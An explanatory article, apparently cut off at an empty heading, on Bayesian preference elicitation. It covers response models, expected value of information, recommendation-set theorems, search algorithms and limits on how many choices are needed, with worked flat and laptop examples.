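# Learning a person's utility function from choices among a few options: how well Bayesian elicitation scales to large option sets

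## The problem: inferring what someone wants from a few choices

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that an adviser or a computer program can choose well for them. It has roots in decision analysis, medicine and market research, and now also matters for recommender systems, which suggest films, products or homes. Bayesian elicitation keeps a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it after each answer. It handles incomplete and unreliable answers well but large option sets poorly. A method that works easily with thirty options may be unusable with a million.

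Someone looking for a flat on a site with 10,000 listings won't read them all, and few people could write down how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to them. But most people can look at two or three flats and pick the one they would take. A program can infer which trade-offs would explain such choices and use them to search the rest of the listings.

Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) argue in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that AI assistants acting for people face the same task of inferring a user's preferences gradually from choices. Language models do not always manage this without special training. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model that recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds. Training on a Bayesian program's recommendations raised the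 model's rate of matching the ideal Bayesian recommendation from about chance to 84%.

### Items, weights and regret

Each flat is an item, and N is the number of items. Every item has d attributes, such as rent, floor area and minutes to work, each expressed as a number. A utility function gives each item a number, higher for items the person prefers. In the linear case this number is a weighted sum of the attributes:

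u(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the item and w the list of weights, which differ from person to person and which the program does not know.

Assuming linear utility greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Estimating a separate preference for every pair of flats would involve N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 flats. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) consider this unrealistic on a small budget of questions and instead give each item a single hidden utility, which would leave 10,000 unknowns here. With linear utility over eight attributes there are only eight unknowns, and a choice between two flats in one street gives information about every flat in the city. However, the utility function cannot account for anything the attributes omit, such as afternoon light or a noisy neighbour.

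The program starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights. The prior often comes from earlier users, as Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*. The posterior is this distribution updated with the user's answers. An item's expected utility is its utility averaged over the current distribution, and the program recommends the item with the highest expected utility. When utility is linear, the program can compute expected utility from the average weights alone, so it can find the recommendation in one pass through the listings.

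Regret measures how far a recommendation falls short:

regret(x; w) = (highest utility of any item under w) − u(x; w)

A program that does not know w cannot compute this regret, but it can compute its expected value. The item with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected utility, because the first term is the same whatever the program recommends (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*).

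A small example with three flats and two possible kinds of tenant shows how this works. The space-first tenant gives space a weight of 0.75 and closeness to work a weight of 0.25, and the commute-first tenant reverses these weights.

| Flat | Space | Closeness | Utility if space-first | Utility if commute-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

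If both kinds of tenant are equally likely, A and B each have expected utility 2.0 and C has 2.2. The program should therefore recommend C, the compromise, even though neither kind of tenant would rank it first. C's regret is 0.3 under either weighting.

### Why ask for choices and not for numbers

The classical way to measure utility is the standard gamble. An interviewer assigns a utility of 1 to the best flat in the listing and 0 to the worst, then offers the person a choice between a middling flat for certain and a lottery that yields the best flat with probability p and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, and that value of p is the middling flat's utility.

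People find this hard. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) report that medical researchers had to train their subjects beforehand and still got inconsistent answers from a significant share of them. Different techniques gave very different utilities for the same person, and even the order in which the interviewer varied p affected the result.

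Ratings are easier to give than comparisons and sometimes cheaper to collect, but Goldberger and Rudi note that one person's thumbs-up need not mean the same as another's. Comparisons avoid this ambiguity. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with the same 15 experts, who rated and compared Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each of three categories of 50 paintings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between experts averaged 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for those based on ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the counts. This supports the case for comparisons only indirectly, because the study measured agreement between experts about aesthetic quality rather than one tenant's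 consistency about flats.

Comparisons cannot put utilities on an absolute scale. Zhao and colleagues still needed ratings to determine how good a painting was, rather than just which painting was better. This hardly matters for recommending a flat, because adding the same amount to every flat's utility doesn't change which one is best.

An elicitation system usually shows the person a slate, a small set of k items, and asks them to pick one. When k = 2, this is a pairwise comparison. Viappiani and Boutilier call the underlying utility function a "methodological convenience", since people may partly construct their preferences while choosing.

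### Three models of how people answer

People misread, tire and click on the wrong thing. A response model is the assumed probability that a person with weights w picks item x from slate S. Viappiani and Boutilier analyse three that recur throughout the literature. In the noiseless model the person never errs:

P(x | S, w) = 1 if x has the highest utility on the slate, and 0 otherwise

Each answer then rules out every weighting under which another item on the slate would be better. The arithmetic is simple, but one mistaken choice eliminates the person's true weights. No later answer can restore them, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything still gives zero.

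The constant-error model allows for slips at a fixed rate β, which must be below 1/k:

P(x | S, w) = 1 − (k − 1)β for the best item, and β for each of the others

A slip is as likely here between a palace and a cellar as between two nearly identical flats. The logistic model removes that oddity:

P(x | S, w) = exp(γ u(x; w)) / Σ exp(γ u(y; w)), summing over all items y on the slate

For two items, the probability of picking x over y is 1 / (1 + exp(−γ [u(x; w) − u(y; w)])), which depends only on the gap between their utilities. The person picks the item with lower utility about 27% of the time when the gap is 1/γ, and less than 1% of the time when it is 5/γ. As γ goes to infinity, the logistic model becomes the noiseless one, with ties broken at random.

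Some authors, including Vendrov and colleagues, write the same model with exp(u/τ) instead of exp(γu), where τ = 1/γ. So γ = 2 is the same as τ = 0.5. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) uses τ = 0.1 for film recommendations, which is γ = 10. "Temperature" normally refers to τ, which is high for erratic choosers, but Viappiani and Boutilier use the word for γ, where high values mean few mistakes. Neither parameter means much without the scale of the utilities, because doubling all the weights and halving γ leaves every choice probability unchanged.

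### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule combines the response model with the prior:

P(w | x chosen from S) = P(x | S, w) P(w) / Σ P(x | S, v) P(v), summing over all candidate weightings v

In the earlier example, the two kinds of tenant each have probability 0.5. Suppose γ is 2, and the person is shown flats A and B and picks A. For a space-first tenant, A is better by 1, so they would pick it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. For a commute-first tenant, A is worse by 1, so they would pick it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives 0.440 and 0.060, which add up to 0.5, the overall probability of the answer. Dividing by that sum gives updated probabilities of 0.88 for space-first and 0.12 for commute-first.

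The posterior becomes the prior for the next question. After a second answer of the same kind, the weights are 0.881 × 0.881 = 0.776 for space-first and 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.014 for the alternative. Dividing by their sum gives space-first a probability of 0.98.

| | Probability of space-first | Expected utility of A | Of B | Of C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.20 | C |
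| After one answer | 0.88 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 2.20 | A |
| After two answers | 0.98 | 2.48 | 1.52 | 2.20 | A |

The first answer changes the recommendation from C to A and raises the best expected utility by 0.18. The second answer doesn't change the recommendation but cuts its expected regret from 0.12 to 0.02. The expected value of information (EVOI), a common measure for choosing questions, is the average rise in the best expected utility over the answers a person might give.

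How much an answer changes the probabilities depends on the response model. A constant-error model with β = 0.12 would give the same first update as the logistic model. But if the utilities of A and B had differed by only 0.1 in each direction, the logistic model would have raised the probability of space-first from 0.50 to only 0.55, while the constant-error model would still have raised it to 0.88.

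The calculation also assumes that, given the weights, each answer is independent of the others. This is reasonable when the second question is about a different pair of flats with similar gaps, but not when the program repeats the first question, because a person who remembers their first answer will probably give it again. Li and colleagues had this problem in their film task. Their logistic model estimated that asking about the same pair again would still be somewhat informative, but their simulated user always gave the same answer to a repeated question, so asking it again wasted a turn.

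### The loop and its origins

The program starts from a prior, then repeatedly picks a slate, shows it to the person and updates on the answer. It stops when some measure of remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold, or when the person has seen a flat they like and leaves. It recommends the item with the highest expected utility at that point.

Bayesian elicitation relies mostly on older ideas. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern contributed expected utility and the standard gamble in the 1940s, Ronald Howard contributed the value of information in 1966, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa contributed a systematic treatment of utility over many attributes in 1976. Analysts in that tradition generally tried to measure a person's utilities precisely before making a decision. Chajewska and colleagues combined the two steps by treating the utility function as a random variable, with a prior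 estimated from other people's utilities, and asking only the questions needed to make the decision.

The test case was prenatal diagnosis, with utility functions that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. The decision model had 108 possible outcomes, but with the looser of two stopping thresholds the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest loss in a single case was 0.28. The questions were still gambles, but most were far from the woman's point of indifference, which made them easy to answer. The answers came from the recorded utilities, not a live interview, so the result is better evidence of how few questions can suffice than of how women would cope with them.

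Chajewska and colleagues valued each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) showed that this fails when no single answer could change the decision but two together could, because a program that looks only one step ahead assigns no value to either question. Boutilier treated elicitation as planning a whole sequence of questions, with a fixed error rate for answers and an explicit penalty for each question. Such planning is much harder to compute, and one-step methods remain the common choice. From 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier extended the Bayesian approach to slates of real items, a format that market researchers already used.

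### Three costs that may grow

A larger option set can make elicitation more demanding in three ways, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

The person's effort goes into answering questions. With linear utility, the number of unknown weights stays at d however many flats the site adds, so the number of questions need not grow in proportion to the number of listings. A denser listing has more near-ties at the top, and telling those apart takes more precise knowledge of the weights, but choosing wrongly between nearly equal flats causes little regret.

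The second difficulty is the computing needed to choose the next slate, which grows directly with N. Vendrov and colleagues estimate that computing one slate's EVOI takes on the order of N × m × k² steps, where m is the number of particles, sampled weightings that stand in for the full distribution. With 10,000 flats, 1,000 particles and slates of two, that is about 40 million steps per slate. Searching all of the roughly 50 million possible slates would take around 2 × 10¹⁵ steps per question, while the person waits for the page to load. With slates of five, there would be roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ slates to search.

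The third demand on computation is updating the posterior, which depends mainly on the number of attributes. The flight task introduced in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) has four attributes with five possible weights each. That makes at most 625 weightings, and a program can update every one of them exactly. Li and colleagues' film task has eight attributes with ten possible weights each, or 100 million combinations, so their program tracks a bell-curve approximation instead. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), which uses the same kind of updating to model how people judge one another's motives, shows that this growth is exponential. The size of a full grid is the number of values per weight raised to the power of the number of weights. Adding a million flats with the same attributes would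 not increase the computation per update, because an answer's probability depends only on the k items on the slate.

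## Mathematical results on choosing the next slate

A question is worth asking only if an answer might change which of the N flats the program recommends, so the obvious way to value a question involves looking at every flat. Most of the mathematical results are about finding a good slate without checking every slate against every item.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the program shows slate S and the person picks x. The program updates its belief and recommends whichever item now has the highest expected utility. Let P(x | S) be the probability of that pick, averaged over the current belief, and let EU(y | x from S) be the expected utility of item y after it. The slate's expected posterior utility (EPU) is the utility the program can expect from its recommendation once it has the answer:

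EPU(S) = Σ P(x | S) × max EU(y | x from S), summing over the items x on the slate and taking the maximum over all N items y

EVOI is the improvement over recommending something straight away:

EVOI(S) = EPU(S) − max EU(y)

The subtracted term is the same for every slate, so the slate with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI. EVOI is never negative, and it is zero when no answer would change the recommendation.

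In the earlier example with three flats and two kinds of tenant, the question about A and B has an EVOI of 0.18, while a question about A and C has an EVOI of only 0.03. If the tenant picks A, the expected utility of A rises to 2.27, but if the tenant picks C, the program recommends C, as it would have done anyway.

For a pair, the sum in EPU has two terms, and *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) evaluates it without sampling. The computation is slow because the program must search all N items for each possible answer, and repeat this for every slate it might show. A million items form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. According to Viappiani and Boutilier, the naive method takes on the order of N^(k+1) × k × m steps, where m is the number of particles. For pairs (k = 2), doubling the catalogue multiplies the work by eight.

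Linear utility reduces the number of steps needed to evaluate a slate, because the program can average the particles' weights once for each answer and then scan the items using only that average. One evaluation then takes roughly N × k + m × k steps. For the earlier case of pairs from 10,000 flats, that is about 22,000 steps per slate, compared with 40 million by the estimate of Vendrov and colleagues. But the number of slates is unchanged, so choosing a single question by evaluating every pair from a million items would still take about 10¹⁸ steps, or some 30 years at a billion steps per second.

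### Information gain as a cheaper measure

One way round the search is to stop asking about recommendations and measure only how much the program learns about the weights. This is information gain. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses it to choose pairs, in a form that is easy to compute:

information gain(S) = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has none. The first term measures how unpredictable the person's answer is to the program, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the program knew the person's weights.

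Both terms matter, because an unpredictable answer can still carry little information. Before the program asks about flats A and B, the two answers are equally likely, and the information gain is 0.47 bits. For a pair whose utilities differ by only 0.1 in each direction, the answer is equally unpredictable, but the information gain is less than 0.01 bits, because the answer would be nearly random even if the program knew the tenant's type. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a system asks about someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. People's answers would vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the films they like.

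Information gain depends only on the k items on the slate and the m particles, so the program can compute it without scanning the catalogue, but it still has to choose among the slates. More seriously, Vendrov and colleagues object that often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation. For example, someone's exact trade-off between a balcony and a lift is irrelevant if all the best flats have both.

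*UpliftMem* (2026), which deals with choosing what an AI agent should retrieve from memory, shows that the two measures rank questions in the same order when the only decision is between two fixed alternatives. Even then, as answers about a continuous utility gap become more precise, the information gain grows without bound, while the decision value approaches a finite limit, the value of choosing correctly every time.

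### Looking only one question ahead

Choosing questions by EVOI is called one-step or myopic choice, because it treats the next question as the last. The failure that Boutilier identified appears in the flats example if flat C is worth 2.4 to both kinds of tenant instead of 2.2. One answer in favour of A would then raise A's expected utility to only 2.38, so C would still be the best choice. No pair of flats has a positive EVOI, so a one-step program would recommend C and stop. Yet two answers that both pointed to the same kind of tenant would raise the expected utility of A or B to 2.48. If the program could ask about two different pairs with the same utility gaps as A and B, its recommendation would be worth 0.06 more on average.

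A program that planned the whole sequence would find this. Boutilier formulated such planning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the program never sees the true state directly and must act on a probability distribution over it. The hidden state is the person's weights. If c is the cost of asking one question, the value V of a belief b is the larger of two quantities:

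V(b) = max { max EU(y),  max over slates S of [ Σ P(x | S) × V(b after x) − c ] }

The program either recommends the best item now or asks another question and continues from the updated belief. The value V of the current belief therefore depends on the values of the beliefs that could follow it. Each of the 50 million pairs from 10,000 flats has two possible answers, so looking one question ahead means considering 10⁸ updated beliefs, and looking two ahead means considering 10¹⁶. The weights are also continuous, which Boutilier notes standard POMDP methods cannot handle. The results below therefore concern one-step choice. They show how to find the best next question efficiently, but that question may not be the best way to begin a series.

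### What a slate is worth as a recommendation

A slate can also serve as a shortlist. If the person simply takes the item they pick, the slate's worth is the expected utility of selection (EUS):

EUS(S) = Σ P(x | S) × EU(x | x from S), summing over the items on the slate

EUS differs from EPU only in omitting the maximum over all N items. When answers are noiseless, the person always chooses the best item on the slate, so EUS is the expected highest utility on the slate under the current belief.

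Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops, an example adapted from Price and Messinger. The buyer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about processor speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life. A laptop's speed score is therefore its utility to the editor, and its battery score is its utility to the executive.

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
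|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

A shop that can show only one laptop should show laptop 2 or 3. Many systems would fill a shortlist of two with both of these, because they have the highest expected utility. The editor would take laptop 2 and the executive laptop 3, each with a utility of 0.6, so this pair's EUS is 0.6. Laptops 1 and 4 are both worse as single recommendations, but together they give every buyer a utility of 1.0. Ranking items one by one misses this better pair because it ignores what else is on the slate.

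All six pairs are equally good as questions. The answer to any of them reveals which kind of buyer the person is, so the program can then recommend the ideal laptop. Each pair has an EVOI of 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45.

We can add a third kind of buyer, as likely as each of the other two, who gives battery life a weight of 0.52 and speed 0.48. This buyer narrowly prefers laptop 3, followed by 2, 4 and 1. No single pairwise question can separate all three kinds of buyer, and some pairs are now better to ask about than others.

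| Pair | EUS, two kinds of buyer | EUS, three kinds | EVOI, three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.683 | 0.297 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.717 | 0.297 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.584 | 0.297 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.716 | 0.285 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.684 | 0.285 |

(The published table has 0.841 for the EUS of laptops 1 and 4, but the listed scores give 0.848, and the EVOI figures here follow from the same scores.)

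The example also shows how EVOI differs from information gain. Every pair separates one of the three kinds of buyer from the other two, so every pair yields 0.92 bits. Four of the pairs single out the editor. The other two single out the executive and leave open whether the buyer is an editor or a balanced buyer. It is slightly harder to serve both of those with one laptop than to serve both an executive and a balanced buyer, so these two pairs have a lower EVOI.

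Laptops 1 and 4 have the highest EUS in both versions, and no pair has a higher EVOI. This turns out to be general.

### Why the best slate to recommend is also a best question

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that a slate with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS) among all slates of size k also has the highest expected value of information (EVOI). The proof for noiseless answers is short.

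Start with a single slate S. Whatever the person picks, the program is free to recommend that same item, and it may find a better one elsewhere in the catalogue. A slate is therefore always worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist:

EPU(S) ≥ EUS(S)

Now build a new slate from S. For each item x on S, let x′ be the item the program would recommend if the person picked x. Let T(S) be the slate made up of these replacements. The central claim is that the new slate is worth at least as much as a shortlist as the old one was as a question:

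EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S)

To see why, consider a person with weights w who would pick x from S. If the program uses S as a question, they end up with x′. If it instead shows them T(S) as a shortlist, they take their favorite from x′ and the other replacements, which cannot be worse than x′. This holds for every w, so it also holds on average.

If two answers lead to the same recommendation, T(S) has fewer than k items. This is harmless here because the program can fill the slate with any other items, and a person who never errs will choose one of them only if it is better.

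To finish, let S* be the slate of size k with the highest EUS, and compare it with any other slate S of that size:

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

No slate is more valuable as a question than S*, which proves the theorem. Substituting S* for S shows that EUS(S*) = EPU(S*).

Because of that equality, when the program shows S* and the person picks an item, that item is already the best recommendation under the updated belief. The person can take it or continue for another round, so the program does not need separate phases for asking and recommending. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) state in the subtitle of *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation. This holds when the program plans only one question ahead. Their proof does not cover planning several questions ahead, where showing a poor shortlist now might still lead to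 a better recommendation later.

The theorem also implies that no question about invented flats can have a higher EVOI than the best question about flats in the listing, because T(S) contains only real items even when S includes invented ones. This result is relevant to an old complaint that preference surveys ask people about products that do not exist.

The argument doesn't rely on linear utility or a particular prior. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalence for general spaces of options and for priors over utility functions with no fixed formula. The converse is false. With two kinds of laptop buyer, asking someone to choose between laptops 2 and 3 is as good as any other question, but those two laptops make the worst shortlist.

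### Searching without trying every slate

EUS is faster to compute than EVOI because it doesn't require a maximum over the whole catalogue. Under noiseless answers, the program computes a slate's EUS from the highest utility on the slate for each of the m particles. An exhaustive search for the best EUS takes on the order of N^k × k × m steps, a factor of N fewer than an exhaustive search for the best EVOI, and by the theorem it finds an equally good question. This is still too slow for a million items. The search also becomes intractable as k grows, although slates are usually small enough that the size of the catalogue matters more.

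**Greedy search** builds the slate one item at a time. It starts with the item of highest expected utility and then repeatedly adds whichever item raises EUS most. This takes about N × k² × m steps. It works reasonably well because noiseless EUS has diminishing returns, a property known as submodularity. For a given person, a new item adds value only to the extent that it beats the best item already on the slate, and that margin can only shrink as the slate grows. A classical theorem on submodular functions then guarantees that greedy search reaches at least this fraction of the best possible EUS:

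1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

The fraction is 75% for pairs, 70% for slates of three and about 63% in the limit of very large slates. It also applies to EPU, by the equivalence theorem. In the example with two kinds of laptop buyer, greedy search starts with laptop 2 or 3, so it cannot reach the best pair, laptops 1 and 4. It ends with an EUS of 0.8, which is 80% of the optimum.

Diminishing returns also mean that an item's gain in one round is an upper limit on its gain in the next. The program can therefore sort the items by their previous gains, recheck them in that order, and stop once the best new gain exceeds all the remaining old ones. This shortcut, called lazy evaluation, often leaves only a few items to check after the first round.

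**Query iteration** uses the replacement step of the proof as an algorithm. The program starts with a slate S, finds the item it would recommend after each possible answer, replaces the original items with those recommendations, and repeats until the slate's EUS stops rising. For noiseless answers, the proof ensures that neither EUS nor EPU falls. Each step needs k scans of the catalogue, so the work per step is proportional to N.

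In another example from Viappiani and Boutilier, each of five items has two attributes. The weight on attribute 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and attribute 2 gets the remaining weight.

| Item | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 |

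Suppose the program starts with items 1 and 3, which both do well on attribute 2. A person prefers item 3 only if their weight on attribute 1 is below 0.17, and item 3 is the best recommendation for such people. Everyone else picks item 1, but item 2 is better for them on average, so the slate becomes items 2 and 3. The dividing line then moves to a weight of 0.38. The best recommendation is item 1 for people below that weight and item 4 for people above it. The slate becomes items 1 and 4, and another round of replacement leaves it unchanged. Over these steps, EUS rises from 0.521 to 0.654 to 0.674, the highest of any pair.

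Query iteration reaches this pair from every starting pair in the example, but it is a local search, so in general it can settle on different slates from different starting points. Viappiani and Boutilier give no theoretical limit on the number of steps, although the slate settled quickly in their simulations. Their general guarantee is that the final EUS is at least 1/k of the best possible, or 50% for pairs. When utilities are not negative, the bound for pairs holds because the final slate is worth at least as much as the best single item, and no pair can be worth more than twice that item.

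Even a useless slate can meet the 50% guarantee. For example, suppose a slate contains only item 2, the best single recommendation. The person can only pick item 2, so the program learns nothing and the process replaces item 2 with itself. The process has settled on a question with an EVOI of zero. A slate of two or more items can shrink to this single item if every possible answer would lead to the same recommendation.

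A suitable starting slate prevents this for noiseless answers. Since EUS never falls, query iteration cannot end at the single best item if it starts from a slate with a higher EUS than that item. One way to find such a slate is by sampling:

1. Put the item with the highest expected utility on the slate.
2. Draw one set of weights from the current belief and find the best item for those weights.
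3. Add that item if it is strictly better, under those weights, than everything already on the slate. Otherwise draw again.
4. Continue until the slate has k items, or until the program has made too many failed attempts.

Every item added this way improves the slate for at least some possible people, so the final question always has positive EVOI. The search can also start from the slate that greedy search finds, in which case the final slate keeps greedy search's stronger guarantee. Starting from a random slate provides neither guarantee.

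Even the 75% guarantee for greedy search is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to EUS and not to the improvement a question brings. In the five-item example, 75% of the best EUS is 0.506, which is less than the 0.550 the program would get by recommending item 2 without asking anything. The guarantee also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 10 to every item's utility wouldn't change anyone's choices, but even worse questions would then meet the 75% threshold. Greedy search does far better than its guarantee on these five items, picking item 2 and then item 1 for an EUS of 0.662 and an EVOI within 0.002 of the best.

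The table below compares the methods. The second column gives the orders of growth from Viappiani and Boutilier. The third applies them to pairs from a million items, with 1,000 particles and linear utility. It uses the averaging shortcut where possible and leaves out the number of attributes.

| Method | Order of steps, any utility function | Steps for a million items | Time at a billion steps per second |
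|---|---|---|---|
| Every slate, by EVOI | N^(k+1) × k × m | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Every slate, by EUS | N^k × k × m | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| Greedy search | N × k² × m | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| Query iteration, per step | N × k × m | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 milliseconds |

These are step counts, not measured times, but they differ so much that the ranking hardly depends on the details. Only greedy search and query iteration could plausibly respond while someone waits. Both still take more steps as N grows, and a program that uses either must be able to go through the whole list of items.

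### What changes when people make mistakes

The results so far assume that the person always picks the best item on the slate. Under the constant-error model, the best shortlist of at most k items is still the best question of at most k items. The size limit is now "at most k" rather than "exactly k" because each extra item is another one the person might pick by mistake, so filling up a short slate, as the noiseless proof does, can make it worse. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the original statement, with exactly k items, holds if the program may show the same item twice.

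Greedy search has a weaker guarantee under this model. EUS still has diminishing returns, but adding an item can now lower it. The best available guarantee is for a randomised version of greedy search, which on average reaches at least 1/e (about 37%) of the optimum.

Logistic errors break the exact equivalence, and the question is by how much. Take a person with known weights choosing between two items whose utilities differ by z. They pick the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(γz)) and lose z when they do, so the expected loss is

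z / (1 + exp(γz))

The average loss is low when z is small, because mistakes are common but lose little utility, and when z is large, because mistakes would lose a lot but hardly ever happen. It is greatest at z = 1.279/γ, where the person errs about 22% of the time and loses 0.279/γ on average. This is the maximum for any pair of items, whatever their utilities, and averaging over uncertain weights cannot raise it.

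For larger slates, the worst case is one good item among k − 1 equally inferior ones. Logistic errors then lower a slate's EUS by at most

Δ = (1/γ) × L((k − 1)/e)

where L is the Lambert W function. L(y) is the number which, multiplied by e raised to that same number, gives y. With γ = 1, Δ is 0.28 for pairs, 0.46 for slates of three, 0.72 for five and 1.10 for ten. Viappiani and Boutilier convey how small this is by imagining two items whose utilities differ by exactly the bound for pairs. A person choosing between them would pick the wrong one 43% of the time.

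The replacement argument now goes through with Δ as a penalty. A person who picks x from S would still receive x′, and T(S) as a shortlist would still be at least as good if they chose from it without error. Since they do make errors, its EUS may be lower by up to Δ. It follows that the best shortlist under logistic errors is worth at least as much as the best question, minus Δ:

EUS(best shortlist) ≥ EPU(best question) − Δ

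Because EPU is never below EUS, showing that shortlist as a question costs at most Δ compared with the best question available.

How useful this is depends on γ. The next table has three pairs from the five-item example, with utilities between 0 and 1.

| Pair | EUS, no errors | EVOI, no errors | EUS, γ = 10 | EVOI, γ = 10 | EUS, γ = 1 | EVOI, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.662 | 0.123 | 0.647 | 0.103 | 0.555 | 0.005 |
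| 1 and 4 | 0.674 | 0.124 | 0.662 | 0.112 | 0.544 | 0.010 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.661 | 0.119 | 0.651 | 0.112 | 0.502 | 0.020 |

At γ = 10, items 1 and 4 are still the best shortlist, and no pair is a better question. The bound here is 0.028, which guarantees that the best shortlist has an EVOI of at least 0.084, without calculating any EVOI. The highest possible EVOI is 0.112. Actual losses tend to be smaller than the bound, and here errors lower the EUS of items 1 and 4 by only 0.012.

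When a person's choices are very noisy, a good question can consist entirely of items that the program should not recommend. At γ = 1, for example, items 1 and 2 make the best shortlist, but items 3 and 4 make the best question. Items 3 and 4 are the two extremes, and their utilities can differ by as much as 1, so a person's choice between them is the least random of any pair. But neither is a safe recommendation. If the person picks item 4, the program should recommend item 2, which is also strong on attribute 1 but less lopsided. If the person picks item 3, it should recommend item 1.

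Query iteration fails in this way. It starts from items 3 and 4, the best question available, replaces them with items 2 and 1, and stops. The new slate is a better shortlist, but the EVOI drops from 0.020 to 0.005.

The difference between the best question's EPU and the best shortlist's EUS is 0.015, within the bound of 0.279. But the bound is uninformative here because it is more than twice the EVOI the best question would have if the person never erred, so a program that asked nothing would also satisfy it. The bound is this loose because the noise is extreme. At γ = 1, a person choosing between these items errs at least 27% of the time, even when one item is perfect and the other worthless.

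EUS can be defined with or without response errors. Viappiani and Boutilier define the best shortlist using the error-prone responses, but they run greedy search on the noiseless version because EUS does not have diminishing returns under logistic errors. Astudillo and colleagues always maximise the noiseless version, which is the expected utility of the item that is truly best on the slate. They prove that the resulting slate's EPU under logistic errors is within the same Δ of the highest EPU that any question could achieve with perfect answers. This is a more demanding standard than the highest EPU achievable with errors, which can never exceed it. When the belief about utilities is a normal distribution, the noiseless EUS of a pair has an exact formula.

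On the five items at γ = 1, the program asks about items 1 and 4 if it uses the noiseless rule. That question has an EVOI of 0.010, twice that of the best shortlist under errors and half that of the best question. All these values are small, and five of the ten possible pairs have an EVOI of zero to three decimal places. When answers are this unreliable, one answer seldom changes the recommendation, so a measure that looks only one question ahead gives the program little basis for choosing between questions.

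## Mathematical results on how many answers are needed

However well a program chooses its slates, each answer carries a limited amount of information. A pick from k items has k possible outcomes, so Q picks can produce at most k^Q different records of answers. If any of N items could turn out to be the best, the program needs a different record for each of them:

k^Q ≥ N, which means Q ≥ log₂ N / log₂ k

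One pick from k options gives at most log₂ k bits of information. Finding the best of a million equally likely candidates without error takes at least 20 pairwise answers or 9 picks from slates of five. For 10,000 flats, the minimum is 14 pairwise answers or 6 picks from slates of five.

An informative prior lowers the average number of answers needed. Suppose a prior learned from earlier users' choices puts 90% of the probability on 1,000 of the million listings, spread evenly, and the other 10% on the rest. Uncertainty about the best listing then falls from 19.9 bits to 11.4, so at least 11.4 pairwise answers are needed on average. People with unusual tastes would still need more.

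Tolerating some regret also reduces the number of answers needed, because one item can then serve many kinds of people. If 1,000 of the million listings were enough to keep everyone within the permitted regret, the program would only have to tell 1,000 cases apart, which takes at least 10 pairwise answers. In the first example with three flats, the compromise flat C has a regret of 0.3 for both kinds of tenant, so a program that tolerates 0.3 can recommend C without asking anything.

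Mistakes bring the number of answers needed back up. A person who picks the wrong item 12% of the time, as in the worked example with flats A and B, conveys at most 0.47 bits per answer. At that rate, it takes about 42 answers to be nearly sure which of a million candidates is best.

### Items with unrelated utilities

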